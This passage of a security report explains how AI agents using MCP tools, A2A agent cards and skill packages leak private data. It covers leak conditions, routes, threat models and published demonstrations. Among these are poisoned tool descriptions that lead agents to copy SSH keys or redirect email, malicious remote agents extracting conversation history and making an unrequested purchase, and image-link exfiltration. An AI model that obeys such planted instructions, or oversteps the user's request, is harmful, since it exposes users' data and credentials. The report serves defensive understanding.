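# Data leaks through tool parameters and skill definitions when AI agents deal with other agents

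## How agents use tools, skills and other agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools and acting on the results. A tool can be any program that the model can call, such as a web search, a calendar or a payment service. Outside companies run many of these tools, and some also run their own agents, which a user's agent may give part of a task. In both cases, the agent decides what data to send based on a description that the outside company wrote. A misleading description can therefore lead the agent to include conversation history or login details in a request that looks ordinary.

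### Context and tool calls

A language model takes in text and produces more text, so it cannot open a file or a network connection by itself. A surrounding program, the host, assembles the model's input, called its context, from the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, descriptions of the available tools, and the results of earlier tool calls. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that gives the tool's name and arguments. The host passes the request on and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there.

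A provider offers a tool by supplying a name, a description and a schema, which is a formal list of the tool's parameters. A parameter is a field that the agent fills with a value, called an argument. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the example of a weather tool with one required parameter, the location, which must be text and which the provider describes as "City name or zip code". When a user asks about the weather in New York, the model enters "New York" as the argument.

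Software can check such a call against the schema, but the check only confirms that the location is present and is a string. A paragraph of private correspondence would pass just as a city name would, since both are strings. A stricter schema, with a list of permitted values or a maximum length, would limit what could be sent, but the party that writes the schema also receives the data.

When a model fills in an argument for a tool call, it can draw on its whole context. This is much of what makes an agent convenient, because a user who mentioned travel dates ten minutes ago does not have to repeat them. But a password from a file the agent opened earlier is in the same context, so the model could put that in an argument too.

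### Tool listings in MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which began at Anthropic, is a standard for connecting agents to tool servers. Its current version dates from 28 July 2026. Its main software kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

According to the Model Context Protocol's architecture page, the host creates a separate client, a small connecting component, for each server, and these clients maintain the security boundaries between servers. The boundaries separate the connections but not the model's context, where descriptions and results from every connected server can end up side by side.

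The client first asks the server for its list of tools, and the server returns a definition of each, which the host gives to the model. When the model later selects a tool, the client sends the server the tool's name and arguments, and the server returns a result. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a definition can contain a name, a display title, a description, icons, an input schema, an output schema and a set of "annotations" about the tool's behaviour. The title and description are free text, as is the description that a provider may attach to each parameter in the input schema. The model relies on these parameter descriptions to decide what to put in each parameter.

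A server may change its list of tools over time and notify clients of the change. It may also respond to a call by asking for more input, such as the user's name on another service, before completing it. A server can therefore request data after someone has read the tool's original definition.

The 2026 version of the protocol also drops sessions, so a server that needs to keep track of a shopping basket, for example, gives the model an identifier to pass back as an argument in later calls. As a result, the arguments of legitimate tool calls now routinely contain strings that mean nothing to a human reader.

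The specification's safeguards differ in force. Clients *must* treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Clients *should* show the user a tool's inputs before calling the server, to avoid "malicious or accidental data exfiltration", and a person *should* always be able to refuse a call. In standards of this kind, "must" is binding, but an implementer may depart from a "should" for good reason. The general principles on the official Model Context Protocol site are firmer, requiring hosts to obtain explicit consent before they expose user data to servers. However, showing users the inputs, which is the most direct way to make that consent informed, remains optional. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) lists related risks, including implicit trust and the ability of agents to call new tools at runtime without being told to.

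### Delegating a task with A2A

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is a standard for agents to find one another and delegate tasks. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), Google published the protocol in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June, version 1.0 froze on 12 March 2026, and the project joined MCP under the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026. The protocol assumes that the remote agent is opaque, meaning that the delegating agent, often called the orchestrator, does not see its model, memory, tools or plans.

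Delegation begins with the agent card, a public file in which a provider lists its agent's identity, address, skills and login requirements. The orchestrator usually requests the card from a fixed path on the provider's web domain. It can also find cards in a curated registry, which A2A's *Agent Discovery* recommends for companies and marketplaces. Alternatively, a developer can configure the address by hand.

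The orchestrator then chooses an agent. According to Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) in *We Have All the Cards*, it places the card's free text in its model's context, and the model decides from that text whether to use the advertised agent, without human review. A card has fourteen top-level fields, eight of them required. The free text is in the agent's name and description, the provider's name, and especially the skill entries, each of which advertises one ability. The A2A specification requires each skill entry to have an identifier, a name, a description and a set of keywords, and also allows example requests. Providers can add free text in less obvious places too, such as the descriptions of protocol extensions and login schemes.

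The orchestrator then sends a message whose parts can hold text, files, web addresses or structured data. An A2A skill entry declares which media types the agent accepts, such as plain text or images, but unlike an MCP tool definition, it has no schema of named parameters. This matters for privacy because the orchestrator's model has to compose the request and judge how much background the other agent needs.

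The remote agent replies with a message if the request is simple, or with a task, a unit of work that the orchestrator can follow through a series of states. One of these states means the agent needs more input. In the specification's example, a client writes "Book me a flight", the remote agent asks for the departure city and destination, and the client answers "From San Francisco to New York". When the work is complete, the agent returns the result as an artifact, such as a document or a set of data.

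Login credentials typically travel in the headers of the web request, separately from the messages themselves, as A2A's *Key Concepts* explains. If a remote agent needs further authorisation during a task, it must by default obtain the credential through a separate channel. The two sides can agree to pass credentials inside messages instead, but this can expose a credential to every agent in a chain. The specification recommends binding the credential to the agent that asked for it, so that no other agent can use it. An orchestrator's model therefore rarely has a good reason to write a password or access key into a message.

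### Two meanings of "skill"

The word "skill" has a second meaning in this field, and the two are easy to confuse because both involve a short description that a model reads.

A skill entry is a few lines in an agent card. The remote agent's provider writes it and the orchestrator's model reads it. Nothing in it runs on the user's machine. If the orchestrator picks the agent, that agent does the work on the provider's systems, using the provider's privileges and whatever data the orchestrator sent.

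A skill package is a folder of instructions that an agent loads to learn a task. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires the folder to contain a file named SKILL.md, with metadata and instructions, and allows it to contain executable scripts. Anyone can write a package, and the user or an employer installs it. The user's own agent reads it in stages. According to Public Agent Wiki's *Agent Skills specification (agentskills/agentskills)*, the agent loads only the names and descriptions of installed packages at startup, then the full instructions when a task matches, and the other files when something refers to them. Anthropic created the format, and the widely used coding agents Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI have adopted it.

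The user's agent follows a skill package's instructions using the tools and data it already has. The package's scripts run wherever the agent runs programs. On a laptop without a sandbox (a walled-off environment for running untrusted code), they may be able to reach the user's own files, stored keys and network connection. Public Agent Wiki's *Agent Skills specification (SKILL.md format, verbatim)* lists an optional metadata field for allowed tools, but the package's author fills it in, so real limits have to come from the host. A deceptive skill package may therefore already be where the data is, whereas a deceptive skill entry exposes data only if it leads an orchestrator to send it out.

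### Why a description works as an instruction

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page, an email or a tool result, so that the model follows them as if they came from its user. This works because a model receives everything in its context as text. Developers can label the source of each part and train the model to give some sources less weight, but nothing in the model strictly separates text it should obey from text it should only consider.

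The purpose of a description is to change what the model does, although the protocols treat it as metadata, like a version number. MCP's specification calls a tool's description "human-readable", and the A2A project's Go library, documented in pkg.go.dev's *a2a* (2026), defines a skill's description as an aid for "clients or users". But "City name or zip code" is an instruction about how to fill in a field, and a model that ignored it would be useless. MCP's design guidance uses this by advising developers to state in a tool's description how long a server keeps its data, so that the model can take account of it before creating any. Ghumare likewise advises A2A developers to think of the example requests in a skill entry as "closer to product copy than to documentation", because other agents use them to route work.

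An agent has to follow a tool's description to use the tool, whereas it can, at least in principle, treat a web page purely as information and not act on any commands in it. The agent should follow the description only as far as it concerns the proper use of the tool, and deciding how far that is takes judgement. For example, a request for the user's home city is reasonable in a weather tool's description but odd, though perhaps not malicious, in a currency converter's.

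Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out that the text of a remote agent's card enters the orchestrator's context before the orchestrator contacts that agent's service. A check that begins with the first message therefore misses the card text that prompted the message.

### What signatures and encryption establish

Both protocols can use standard web encryption, and A2A requires it in production. Encryption stops outsiders from reading or altering data in transit. The server's certificate lets a client confirm that it has reached the intended domain.

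A2A also lets a provider sign its card. The provider puts the card into a standard form, with a fixed order of fields and fixed spacing, and uses a private key to compute a signature over it. The client then fetches the matching public key and checks the signature, as the Agentic AI Foundation's developer guide describes. If anyone has changed even one letter of the card, the check fails. This protects against tampering that, according to *Card Signing*, a manual page for the agent-building framework AG2, could redirect calls to another host, remove a login requirement, or advertise abilities that the real agent lacks. Signing is optional, however, and A2A only recommends that clients verify a signature where they find one. MCP's specification does not list a signature among the fields of a tool definition.

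A valid signature shows that the holder of a certain key issued this card and that it has not changed since, but not that its contents are true. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues note that a correctly signed card may still contain deceptive claims about what an agent can do, or text meant to sway the orchestrator's reasoning. A dishonest provider can register a domain, obtain a certificate and sign its own card, and the card will pass every check. The signature also doesn't cover what the remote agent does with the data it receives. Knowing a card's origin is still useful because it gives a client a name to look up, allow or block. Automated vetting attempts to judge the card's content.

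### A hotel booking through both protocols

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel in Lisbon for two nights from 14 March, for one person, at no more than 150 euros a night. Earlier in the conversation, the user mentioned that the trip is for a hospital appointment. The agent has also looked at the user's calendar, and the host holds a login for the user's email.

With MCP, the agent connects to a hotel company's server, which lists one tool for searching and another for booking. The model calls the search tool with the city, dates, number of guests and price limit. The server returns three rooms, each with an identifier. The host shows them to the user, who picks one and approves the booking. The model then calls the booking tool with the room's identifier, the user's name, an email address and a one-time reference from a payment service, and receives a confirmation number.

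With A2A, the orchestrator fetches the card of a travel company's agent and finds a skill entry for hotel bookings. It sends a message with the city, dates, number of guests and price limit. The travel agent opens a task, searches with its own tools, which the orchestrator cannot see, and offers a room. It also asks for the guest's name, contact address and payment reference, and whether the guest wants breakfast. The orchestrator checks with the user and replies. The travel agent books the room and returns the confirmation as an artifact.

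| Party | Data it properly receives |
|---|---|
| The user's agent and its host | The conversation, the calendar entries it looked up, all tool results |
| Hotel search tool (MCP) | City, dates, number of guests, price limit |
| Hotel booking tool (MCP) | Room identifier, name, email address, payment reference |
| Travel company's agent (A2A) | City, dates, number of guests, price limit; then name, email address, payment reference and the answer about breakfast |
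| The hotel itself | Name, contact address, dates, room, breakfast, proof of payment |

None of the outside parties needs the hospital appointment, the rest of the calendar or the email login. The travel company's agent receives more data than either MCP tool, which is appropriate because it does the work of both. It receives that data in free-form messages that the orchestrator's model writes.

The table would change if the user had asked for a hotel within walking distance of the hospital. The hospital's address would then belong in the search, though the reason for the visit still would not. No list of sensitive words could settle this in advance, because whether the address should be shared depends on the booking.

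## What must happen for data to leak, and by which routes

In the hotel booking, the hospital appointment stays private only if the agent's model leaves it out of every request it writes. A misleading description can change what the model writes, but several things must go wrong before an outsider gets the data, and these differ by route.

### Three conditions for a leak through arguments

*ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) names three conditions that a malicious tool typically needs to steal an agent's context. The agent must select the tool for its task, it must put the private material into the tool's arguments, and the tool's code must then send those arguments to the attacker.

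The condition about arguments matters because a tool normally receives only the parts of the conversation that the agent passes to it. If the agent passes a currency converter only an amount and two currency codes, the converter has no other data from the conversation to leak, even if its code is malicious.

For any one task, the chance of a leak through a given tool is therefore a product:

P(leak) = P(selected) × P(private data in arguments | selected) × P(passed on | selected, private data in arguments)

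The vertical bar means "given that", so the middle term is the share of calls to this tool that contain private data. Suppose an agent selects the tool in half of its tasks and includes private data in 40% of those calls, and the tool always passes the data on. With these invented figures, the chance of a leak is 0.5 × 0.4 × 1, or 20%. If the host blocks the tool, the first factor is zero, so the chance is zero. Jia and colleagues note that an agent that never selects a malicious tool cannot leak its context through that tool. The chance is also zero if the model never puts private data in the arguments, or if the tool has no way to send anything out.

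Lowering a factor without eliminating it gives much less protection, because agents repeat tasks. A 1% chance of a leak per task becomes about a 63% chance of at least one leak over a hundred independent tasks. The factors can also be correlated, since one description may make the model more likely both to choose a tool and to fill in its fields. Multiplying a selection rate from one experiment by a leakage rate from another can therefore give a misleading estimate.

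The third condition is often met automatically. If the tool runs on its provider's server, the call itself delivers the arguments to the provider, so the user's side can only intervene before the call is sent. If the tool runs on the user's machine, blocking its network access can help. But *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) includes a malicious tool that saves what it receives in a local file for later collection, so the block would also have to cover later runs and other programs.

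Hu and colleagues also give three conditions, but theirs are different: a user installs the tool, the agent selects it, and its code is malicious. Installation could be an additional first factor in the product above. Their list has no condition about arguments because it covers all kinds of harm, and a tool running with the user's privileges can do many of them without receiving any arguments.

### The routes out

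Arguments are one of at least seven routes, which differ in where the data starts, what carries it and who receives it.

| Route | Source | Carrier | Recipient | Must the model cooperate? | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments to a hostile tool | Context | Tool call | The tool's provider | Yes, it writes the arguments | Host's log of tool calls, with full arguments |
| Message to a remote agent | Context, attached files | A2A message | The agent's provider and anyone it delegates to | Yes, it writes the message | Orchestrator's log of sent messages |
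| Trusted tool, wrong destination | Context, including other tools' results | Email, shared file, payment note | Whoever owns the address | Yes, it supplies content and address | Tool-call log; the service's record of recipients |
| Outbound web address | Context | The address itself | The website's owner | Yes, it writes or opens the address | Log of web requests, with full addresses |
| Rendered content | Context | Image or other link in the agent's reply | Owner of the linked site | Yes, but it makes no tool call | Unformatted reply; the display program's web requests |
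| Script that reads files | Files, environment variables | The script's own connection | Address chosen by the script | Only in running the script | File and system-call traces; network capture |
| Secret in printed output or logs | Files, environment variables | Output that the host captures | The context, then any route above | Not for the printing; yes for most onward routes | Captured output; conversation transcript |

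In the first five routes the model itself writes the data out, so a complete record of its output contains the leak, though perhaps in a disguised form. That record doesn't cover what the recipient does with the data. Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) point out in *A2ABreak* that A2A gives a client no way to verify what a remote agent does with a delegated task. An orchestrator's log can show that details of the hospital appointment went to the travel company, but not that the company sold them.

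Data can leak without a hostile program receiving the call, because the agent can use a trusted tool to send it to the wrong destination. An email service, for example, is working correctly when it delivers a message to the address it was given. The bad instruction can come from a different tool's description or result. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which a malicious weather server used legitimate banking tools to find and extract account balances, so inspecting the banking tools alone would have found nothing wrong.

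A web address can carry data because the site receives the path and any query text with each request, even if the page doesn't exist. Du and colleagues describe this as a way to extract the memories that chatbots store about their users. Rendered content works similarly, but the agent doesn't open the address itself. It writes a reply containing an image link, and the user's chat program fetches the image to display it, so no tool call is logged.

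A script, by contrast, can take data that the model has never seen. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, use the term "ambient authority" to describe how an installed skill package inherits the privileges of the program that runs it, without separate permission for each credential. Those privileges often cover configuration files and environment variables. Environment variables are named values that the operating system passes to programs, and they commonly hold access keys.

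To observe such leaks, Chen and colleagues ran skill packages in isolated containers stocked with fake credentials that carried a marker unique to the package under test. They recorded network traffic, system calls, file activity and printed output, because each record shows only part of the route. For example, a file trace can show that a script opened a credential file, but not that the contents left the machine.

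Printed output is an easy route to overlook because in ordinary software a line printed for debugging only reaches the developer's screen. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* that an agent's host captures that output and inserts it into the context. If the output contains a secret, no outsider has it yet, but a later prompt injection in the same conversation can reach it.

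Researchers have not settled how common this is. Chen and colleagues found credentials exposed through logs and similar output in 352 of 17,022 sampled packages. Li and colleagues screened all 48,682 packages in another registry, checked by hand the 433 with the clearest signs of a leak, and confirmed 22. A sample of the remaining alerts suggested about 125 more. The two studies used different registries and different methods. Chen's team ran packages, which also reveals secrets that appear only at run time.

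### Conversation history and credentials

An agent's context includes the conversation history from the start, but usually not credentials. Jia and colleagues distinguish the context of the current task, such as the user's request and the steps so far, from material that persists between tasks, such as stored memories and the list of installed tools. The persistent material is typically stored in files or databases, where a tool with the agent's file privileges may be able to read it. Hu and colleagues make the same distinction and class credentials as stored material, often kept in a plain configuration file.

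A user who denies tools access to those files therefore protects credentials from hostile scripts but does not protect the conversation. Even stored material is not fully protected. When Jia and colleagues tested this restriction with the list of installed tools, they found that the list could still leak through arguments because the agent had already loaded it into the context.

Credentials are also easier to recognise in outgoing data than a sentence about a hospital appointment, because many access keys begin with a fixed prefix. Chen and colleagues used these prefixes to search for keys.

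Data can move between an agent's context and the files on disk during a task. A password enters the context when the agent opens the file that holds it, and a tool can save part of the conversation to disk.

### Oversharing without an attacker

An agent can send too much without anyone tricking it. Du and colleagues describe an assistant that, in an email to a man's manager, mentions that he is talking to other companies about a new job. *Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) describes a holiday booking in which the agent reads the user's whole calendar, including medical appointments, and gives the booking agent a payment token that stays valid for hours or days. *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* (Huang and Habler, 2025) attributes such disclosures to broad permissions, mistakes in handling data and model errors.

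In an induced leak, by contrast, someone has written text to obtain the data. The two kinds of leak can leave identical log entries. One way to tell them apart is to repeat the task with neutral text in place of the suspect text and see whether the data is still sent.

Chen and colleagues did something close to this with credentials. They ran each suspect skill package three times on its advertised task and three times with hostile instructions planted in the material it processed. In 237 packages, credentials leaked under attack but at most once in ordinary use. Another 1,099 sent credentials in ordinary use but leaked none in the attack runs. Reviewers compared what those 1,099 did with what their documentation declared, and judged 907 harmless, 181 negligent and 11 malicious. Comparing the two sets of runs can therefore show the effect of planted instructions, but judging the intentions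 of a package's author took human review.

A hotel company might add a required field for the reason for the trip because its marketing department likes to know. The field's description would lead the agent to disclose the hospital appointment, yet the company would hardly count as an attacker. Chen and colleagues avoid judging motive by defining a credential leak as exposure to a recipient or channel "neither declared by nor required for the skill's stated functionality". That definition works less well when a provider is open about an excessive request, since the request would then count as declared.

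Checking descriptions for hostile text can catch induced leaks, but an agent may still send too much data in response to an honest description.

### Why access rights are not enough

Access control decides whether a party may take an action. In the Lisbon example, the agent may read the calendar to check the dates and write to the travel company to book the room. A message to the company that mentions the hospital appointment breaks neither rule. Access control checks each step separately, so it does not prevent the harm that occurs when the agent obtains data in one step and sends it out in another.

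Narrower rights help in some cases. Louck and colleagues propose a permission that lets the agent see only the times when the user is free, so the appointment would never enter the context. But to find a hotel near the hospital, the agent would need the appointment's details, and a control would then have to follow the data from the calendar to the message. Information-flow control does this by labelling data and checking the labels before the data leaves.

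Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Canary-Mas*, express the gap between a correct message and a proper use of it in a formula:

Auth(x, a) = Valid(x) and Allowed(x, a)

Here x is something that agents exchange, such as an agent card, a message or a result, and a is an action that relies on it. Valid(x) is true if x meets the protocol's requirements for identity, format and interaction. Allowed(x, a) is true if the task gives x the authority for that action. Relying on x for that action is authorised only if both are true. Signatures, credentials and schemas are evidence that x is valid, but evidence that it is allowed has to come from the participants' roles, the limits of what the user delegated and the rules about who may receive what.

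In one example, a coordinating agent asks a payment service whether a batch of payments has been approved, then passes the answer to a payment operator. Misleading details in a service's listing lead the coordinator to ask the wrong service. That service has a genuine identity and returns a well-formed answer, but it has no authority to approve payments. The operator may mark the batch ready for submission, or may check the evidence of approval and keep the batch on hold.

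The formula also applies to outgoing data. If x is the message about the hotel and a is sending it to the travel company, x can satisfy every rule of A2A, yet sending it can still be improper because it mentions the hospital. Allowed is hard to work out. Liu and colleagues gave their test tasks a written contract that fixes each participant's role, data access and authority to decide. A user who types "book me a hotel in Lisbon" supplies only a fraction of that information, so the rest has to be inferred.

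### Threat models of A2A

A threat model sets out who might attack a system, what they can do and what they could gain. *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging Google's A2A Protocol* (Habler, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presented one in the month the protocol appeared. The paper uses MAESTRO, a framework that divides an agent system into seven layers, and lists ten threats. Three directly concern data reaching the wrong party: a forged agent card on a lookalike domain, a fake server to which an attacker diverts traffic by interfering with the network, and an agent card with instructions planted in its text.

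They recommend signatures to counter forged cards, and cleaning and validating the text to counter planted instructions. Some of the suggested cleaning, such as a list of permitted characters, would let through a false claim in plain English. Huang and Habler's companion article rates a server posing as a trusted company as medium likelihood and potentially very high impact. These ratings are expert judgements, and the two documents share authors, so they don't independently support each other.

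*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) compares A2A with MCP and two less widely studied protocols, Agora and ANP. It identifies twelve risks, including the leakage of context through poor control of data exchange. Each risk is scored from 1 to 3 for likelihood and for impact, and the two scores are multiplied. These numbers are ranks, also based on judgement, because the protocols had few public deployments to supply incident data. The paper takes its list of known threats from earlier publications, including the one by Louck and colleagues, so its agreement with them about long-lived and overly broad tokens adds little new evidence.

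Lotfi and colleagues assume instead that every party, including the attacker, obeys the A2A specification and turns on every optional safeguard. They used language models to convert the text of version 1.0 into a map of 37 states and 76 transitions, then searched it for harmful sequences in which the rules permit every step. They report eleven gaps. In one, a provider advertises a skill it does not have, receives a confidential task, keeps the data and returns an invented result. This failure still occurred in a machine-checked model that included A2A's existing protections. It disappeared once the team added a third party's attestation of the skill, though that attestation would not cover how the agent behaves once it is running.

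Two of the other gaps concern data that has already reached a remote agent. A2A ties each task to the client that created it, but has no such rule for the longer conversation that contains the tasks. Another client that knows the conversation's identifier may therefore receive answers that draw on the first client's data. A2A also does not pass the original user's identity along a chain of agents. This weakens the advice to bind a credential to the agent that requested it, because in a longer chain the protocol never identifies that agent. The researchers reported both problems to the A2A project, and its steering committee has responded.

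| Threat model | Assumed attacker | Main concern | Leaks with no attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habler and colleagues | Outsiders, rogue agents and insiders | Threats across the whole system | Briefly, as misconfiguration |
| Huang and Habler | Much the same | The same layers, with risk ratings | Yes |
| Louck and colleagues | Often none | Payment and personal data | Yes |
| Anbiaee and colleagues | Malicious people and compromised agents | Comparison of four protocols | Yes, as accidental failures |
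| Lotfi and colleagues | A participant that obeys every rule | Gaps in the specification | No |
| Guirao Aguilera and colleagues | Whoever controls an agent card | The choice of a remote agent | No |
| Liu and colleagues | A legitimate participant with ordinary privileges | Effects on the finished task | No |

The assumed attacker largely determines which safeguards look adequate. Card signing, for example, stops a forger but not a dishonest provider. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues distinguish an attacker who sets up a new domain from one who takes over an established provider's domain. They consider the takeover more severe because the attacker benefits from earlier vetting and allowlists. Liu and colleagues exclude compromised machines and supply-chain attacks, so their model does not cover hostile scripts in skill packages. An organisation that adopted only that model could inspect every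 message between its agents and still miss a script that reads a key from disk and sends it out over a separate connection.

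## Demonstrations by security researchers

Since April 2025, security researchers have built working examples of many of these leaks. Their reports usually describe which data left the agent and what the user could see at the time.

### Tool descriptions

In *MCP Security Notification* (2025), Invariant Labs, a firm that sells security controls for agents, connected the coding agent Cursor to a server with a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions for the model, and its schema had a spare text field. When the user asked for a sum, the agent opened two files on the user's machine and copied their contents into the call, so the server needed no access to the user's disk. One file was a settings file that typically holds login details for other tool servers. The other was a private SSH key, which lets its holder log in to remote machines.

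Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog simplified the arguments and did not show the key even when the user expanded it. Invariant Labs published no reply from Cursor alongside the test.

In a second test, the firm connected Cursor to both a trusted email server and the hostile one. The adding tool's description contained false instructions for using the email tool, and the agent sent every email to the attacker's address, even when the user had named a different recipient. The agent did not have to call the hostile tool, because the data left through the trusted one. The wrong address appeared only in the arguments of the email call.

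Three weeks later, *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history*, by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, explained how a tool's description can direct the model to pass on the whole conversation so far, including the results of other tools, once a certain everyday phrase comes up. The tool stays idle until then, so someone who tried it for a few minutes would probably notice nothing. The host loads the description when it connects to the server, so the attack can work even if the user never asks for the tool.

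Trail of Bits argues that attackers may prefer stealing the conversation to taking over the user's computer. A takeover is easier to detect and may yield little if the host program runs in an isolated container, but the conversation may still contain access keys that people pasted in while asking for help with a technical problem. This is a judgement about attackers' incentives, and the firm did not report how often its example worked.

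Both firms relied on instructions in the tool's description, but *Exploiting MCP Tool Parameters* (Pearcy, 2025) describes an attack that needs none. Pearcy, a researcher at the security company HiddenLayer, gave the Claude Desktop app another adding tool, with an innocent description and extra fields that addition does not need. The model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, filled in the extra fields. Depending on the field, the tool received the conversation history, the inputs and outputs of earlier calls to other servers' tools, the list of available tools, the model's written reasoning or the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). The tool's code then forwarded some of this to an outside web address.

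A model can invent plausible text to fill a field, so Pearcy checked some of the results. The system prompt closely matched versions already public, with a few new details, and the reasoning closely matched what Claude had displayed. The model's responses varied, and Pearcy had to search for fields that worked.

A scanner that looks for commands in tool descriptions would have found none here. Pearcy advises client developers to block any tool that has unused parameters. That is feasible when the tool's code is on the user's machine, but a client cannot inspect how a remote server uses the fields it receives.

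### Agent cards and remote agents

LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle*, by a consultant at SpiderLabs, formerly part of Trustwave, examines how an orchestrator selects an agent. The consultant set up an orchestrator and four dummy agents on one machine. One agent converted currencies, and another had a card with exaggerated claims about its abilities and a request for priority. Given a question about the pound and the dollar, the orchestrator's model identified the currency agent as the most appropriate in its reasoning, but then chose the agent with the exaggerated claims.

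No private data leaked in this test, since the request was only about an exchange rate and the agents returned fixed answers. In the scenario, an attacker has already broken into one of an organisation's agents and wants to receive tasks meant for the others. The user would still get an answer, which the attacker could falsify. There was no vendor to respond, and the consultant did not think the A2A protocol was necessarily at fault.

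Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning*, from March 2026, demonstrates a data leak in a simulated hotel booking, where the user gives a name, a destination, dates and payment card details. The host had collected the remote agents' cards before the user asked for anything. Instructions in one agent card led the model to send the full booking request to an outside address, then delegate the task as usual. The user would have had little reason to suspect anything, because the booking continued normally.

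The attack depended on the host's model having a general tool for sending web requests. It also sent the outside address the same booking details that the hotel agent was about to receive, so an attacker who ran that agent would gain little from the extra request. The risk would be greater if a card could have this effect even when its agent was not chosen. This is possible in principle, because Keysight's host showed the model every stored card. Keysight, which sells a product that runs this attack as a test, published no success rate.

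In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated how a malicious agent can extract data from an agent that delegates a task to it. A user asked a financial assistant for an investment portfolio and then for news about the AI market. The assistant delegated the news request to a research agent that Unit 42 had made malicious. Before answering, the research agent asked a series of harmless-looking questions. In its replies, the financial assistant disclosed the earlier conversation, its system instructions, and the names and schemas of its tools.

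The assistant's log contained 17 entries for this hidden exchange, all between the original request and the final answer. Unit 42 could see the exchange in a developer's interface, but an ordinary chat window would probably have shown only the news summary. In a second test, the research agent got the assistant to buy ten shares that the user had not asked for.

Because A2A lets a remote agent ask for more input, the assistant had to judge which questions the task justified. Unit 42 attributes the problem to the trust that agents place in one another, not to a vulnerability in the protocol. Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents*, prepared with a coordination team from Google, likewise says that A2A's risks come from how people implement and use it.

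Unit 42 also argued that MCP servers could not mount such an attack, because they generally handle each call separately and do not use models of their own. This argument has weakened, since MCP servers can also ask for more input and providers can run models behind them.

### Flaws disclosed in products in 2026

Researchers also found leaks in finished products. Several began with an email or a web page instead of a description, but they also ended with private data in an outgoing request.

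Copilot Cowork is a Microsoft agent that can read almost anything its user can read in Microsoft 365. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, from May 2026, describes an attack that begins when a user uploads a skill package found online and asks for a review of the week's work. The package's instructions lead the agent to collect links that let anyone download the user's files and to put those links in a Teams message to the user. When the user opens the message, Teams loads images from an outside site using web addresses that contain the links, so the site receives them.

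Microsoft's *Application card* for Cowork states that it shows an approval dialog before it sends an email or posts in Teams. PromptArmor, a company that monitors AI products for security risks, found that Cowork sent messages to the user's own account without one. The activity display listed the Teams action but not the hostile content. The test succeeded in all five trials, using a file in which five of the 81 lines were hostile. Claude Opus 4.7, the more advanced of the two models Cowork was using, leaked more documents when PromptArmor selected it directly.

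In July, *The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026) reported a leak from the ordinary Claude chat app, which keeps a summary of the user's past conversations and can open web pages. Anthropic had anticipated that an attacker might ask the model to write private data into a web address, so the page-opening tool accepted an address only if it came from the user, search results or a page the tool had already opened.

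The third source allowed data to leak because a website could offer Claude several links, and the links Claude chose would reveal information to the site's owner. Paul used this to make Claude send his own name, employer and home town to a test server while the conversation on screen looked normal. A home town is a common answer to a bank's security question.

The year's other disclosures include two from January. Willison (2026) discussed Paul's finding in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, and Willison's earlier notes describe how Superhuman's email assistant sent out the contents of dozens of messages, some of them financial or medical. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published two days after Anthropic released a preview of Cowork, showed the agent uploading a user's files to an attacker's account. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork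 Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* describes a separate flaw that let a script in a skill package reach the internet from an environment meant to block such access.

The most recent demonstration is *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December. It describes three ways an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak work data. The user did not have to open the email. Copilot retrieved it while handling an ordinary request, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026).

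| Flaw | Vendor's response |
|---|---|
| Superhuman's email assistant | The company issued a fix |
| Claude Cowork, file uploads | Unresolved when PromptArmor published |
| Copilot Cowork, messages to the user | PromptArmor reported no fix; administrators can block file downloads, but users then cannot open those files in desktop apps such as Word |
| Copilot Cowork, network access from scripts | Microsoft confirmed on 19 August 2026 that it had mitigated the flaw |
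| Claude chat, web pages | Anthropic stopped the tool from following links in pages it had fetched |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, ReLeak | Microsoft patched the three routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026 |

Most of these products already restricted outgoing data, and the leaks went through exceptions to the restrictions. Superhuman's assistant could load images from a Google domain that also hosts forms, and anyone can create a form to collect data. Claude Cowork could connect only to listed domains, but the list included Anthropic's own domain, which accepted uploads to any customer's account. Copilot Cowork exempted messages to the user. The exceptions had ordinary uses, which helps explain why the vendors allowed them.

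Vendors have also disagreed about whether such reports describe security flaws. Anthropic paid Paul no reward, saying it had already found the problem itself. In 2025 it had closed a report about uploads from Claude to an attacker's account. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, it later told the researcher that such leaks were in scope for its reporting programme and that it should not have closed the report. Willison noted in November 2025 that Google listed data leaks from its coding tool Antigravity as known issues, which made them ineligible for rewards while it worked on fixes.

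### How much a demonstration can prove

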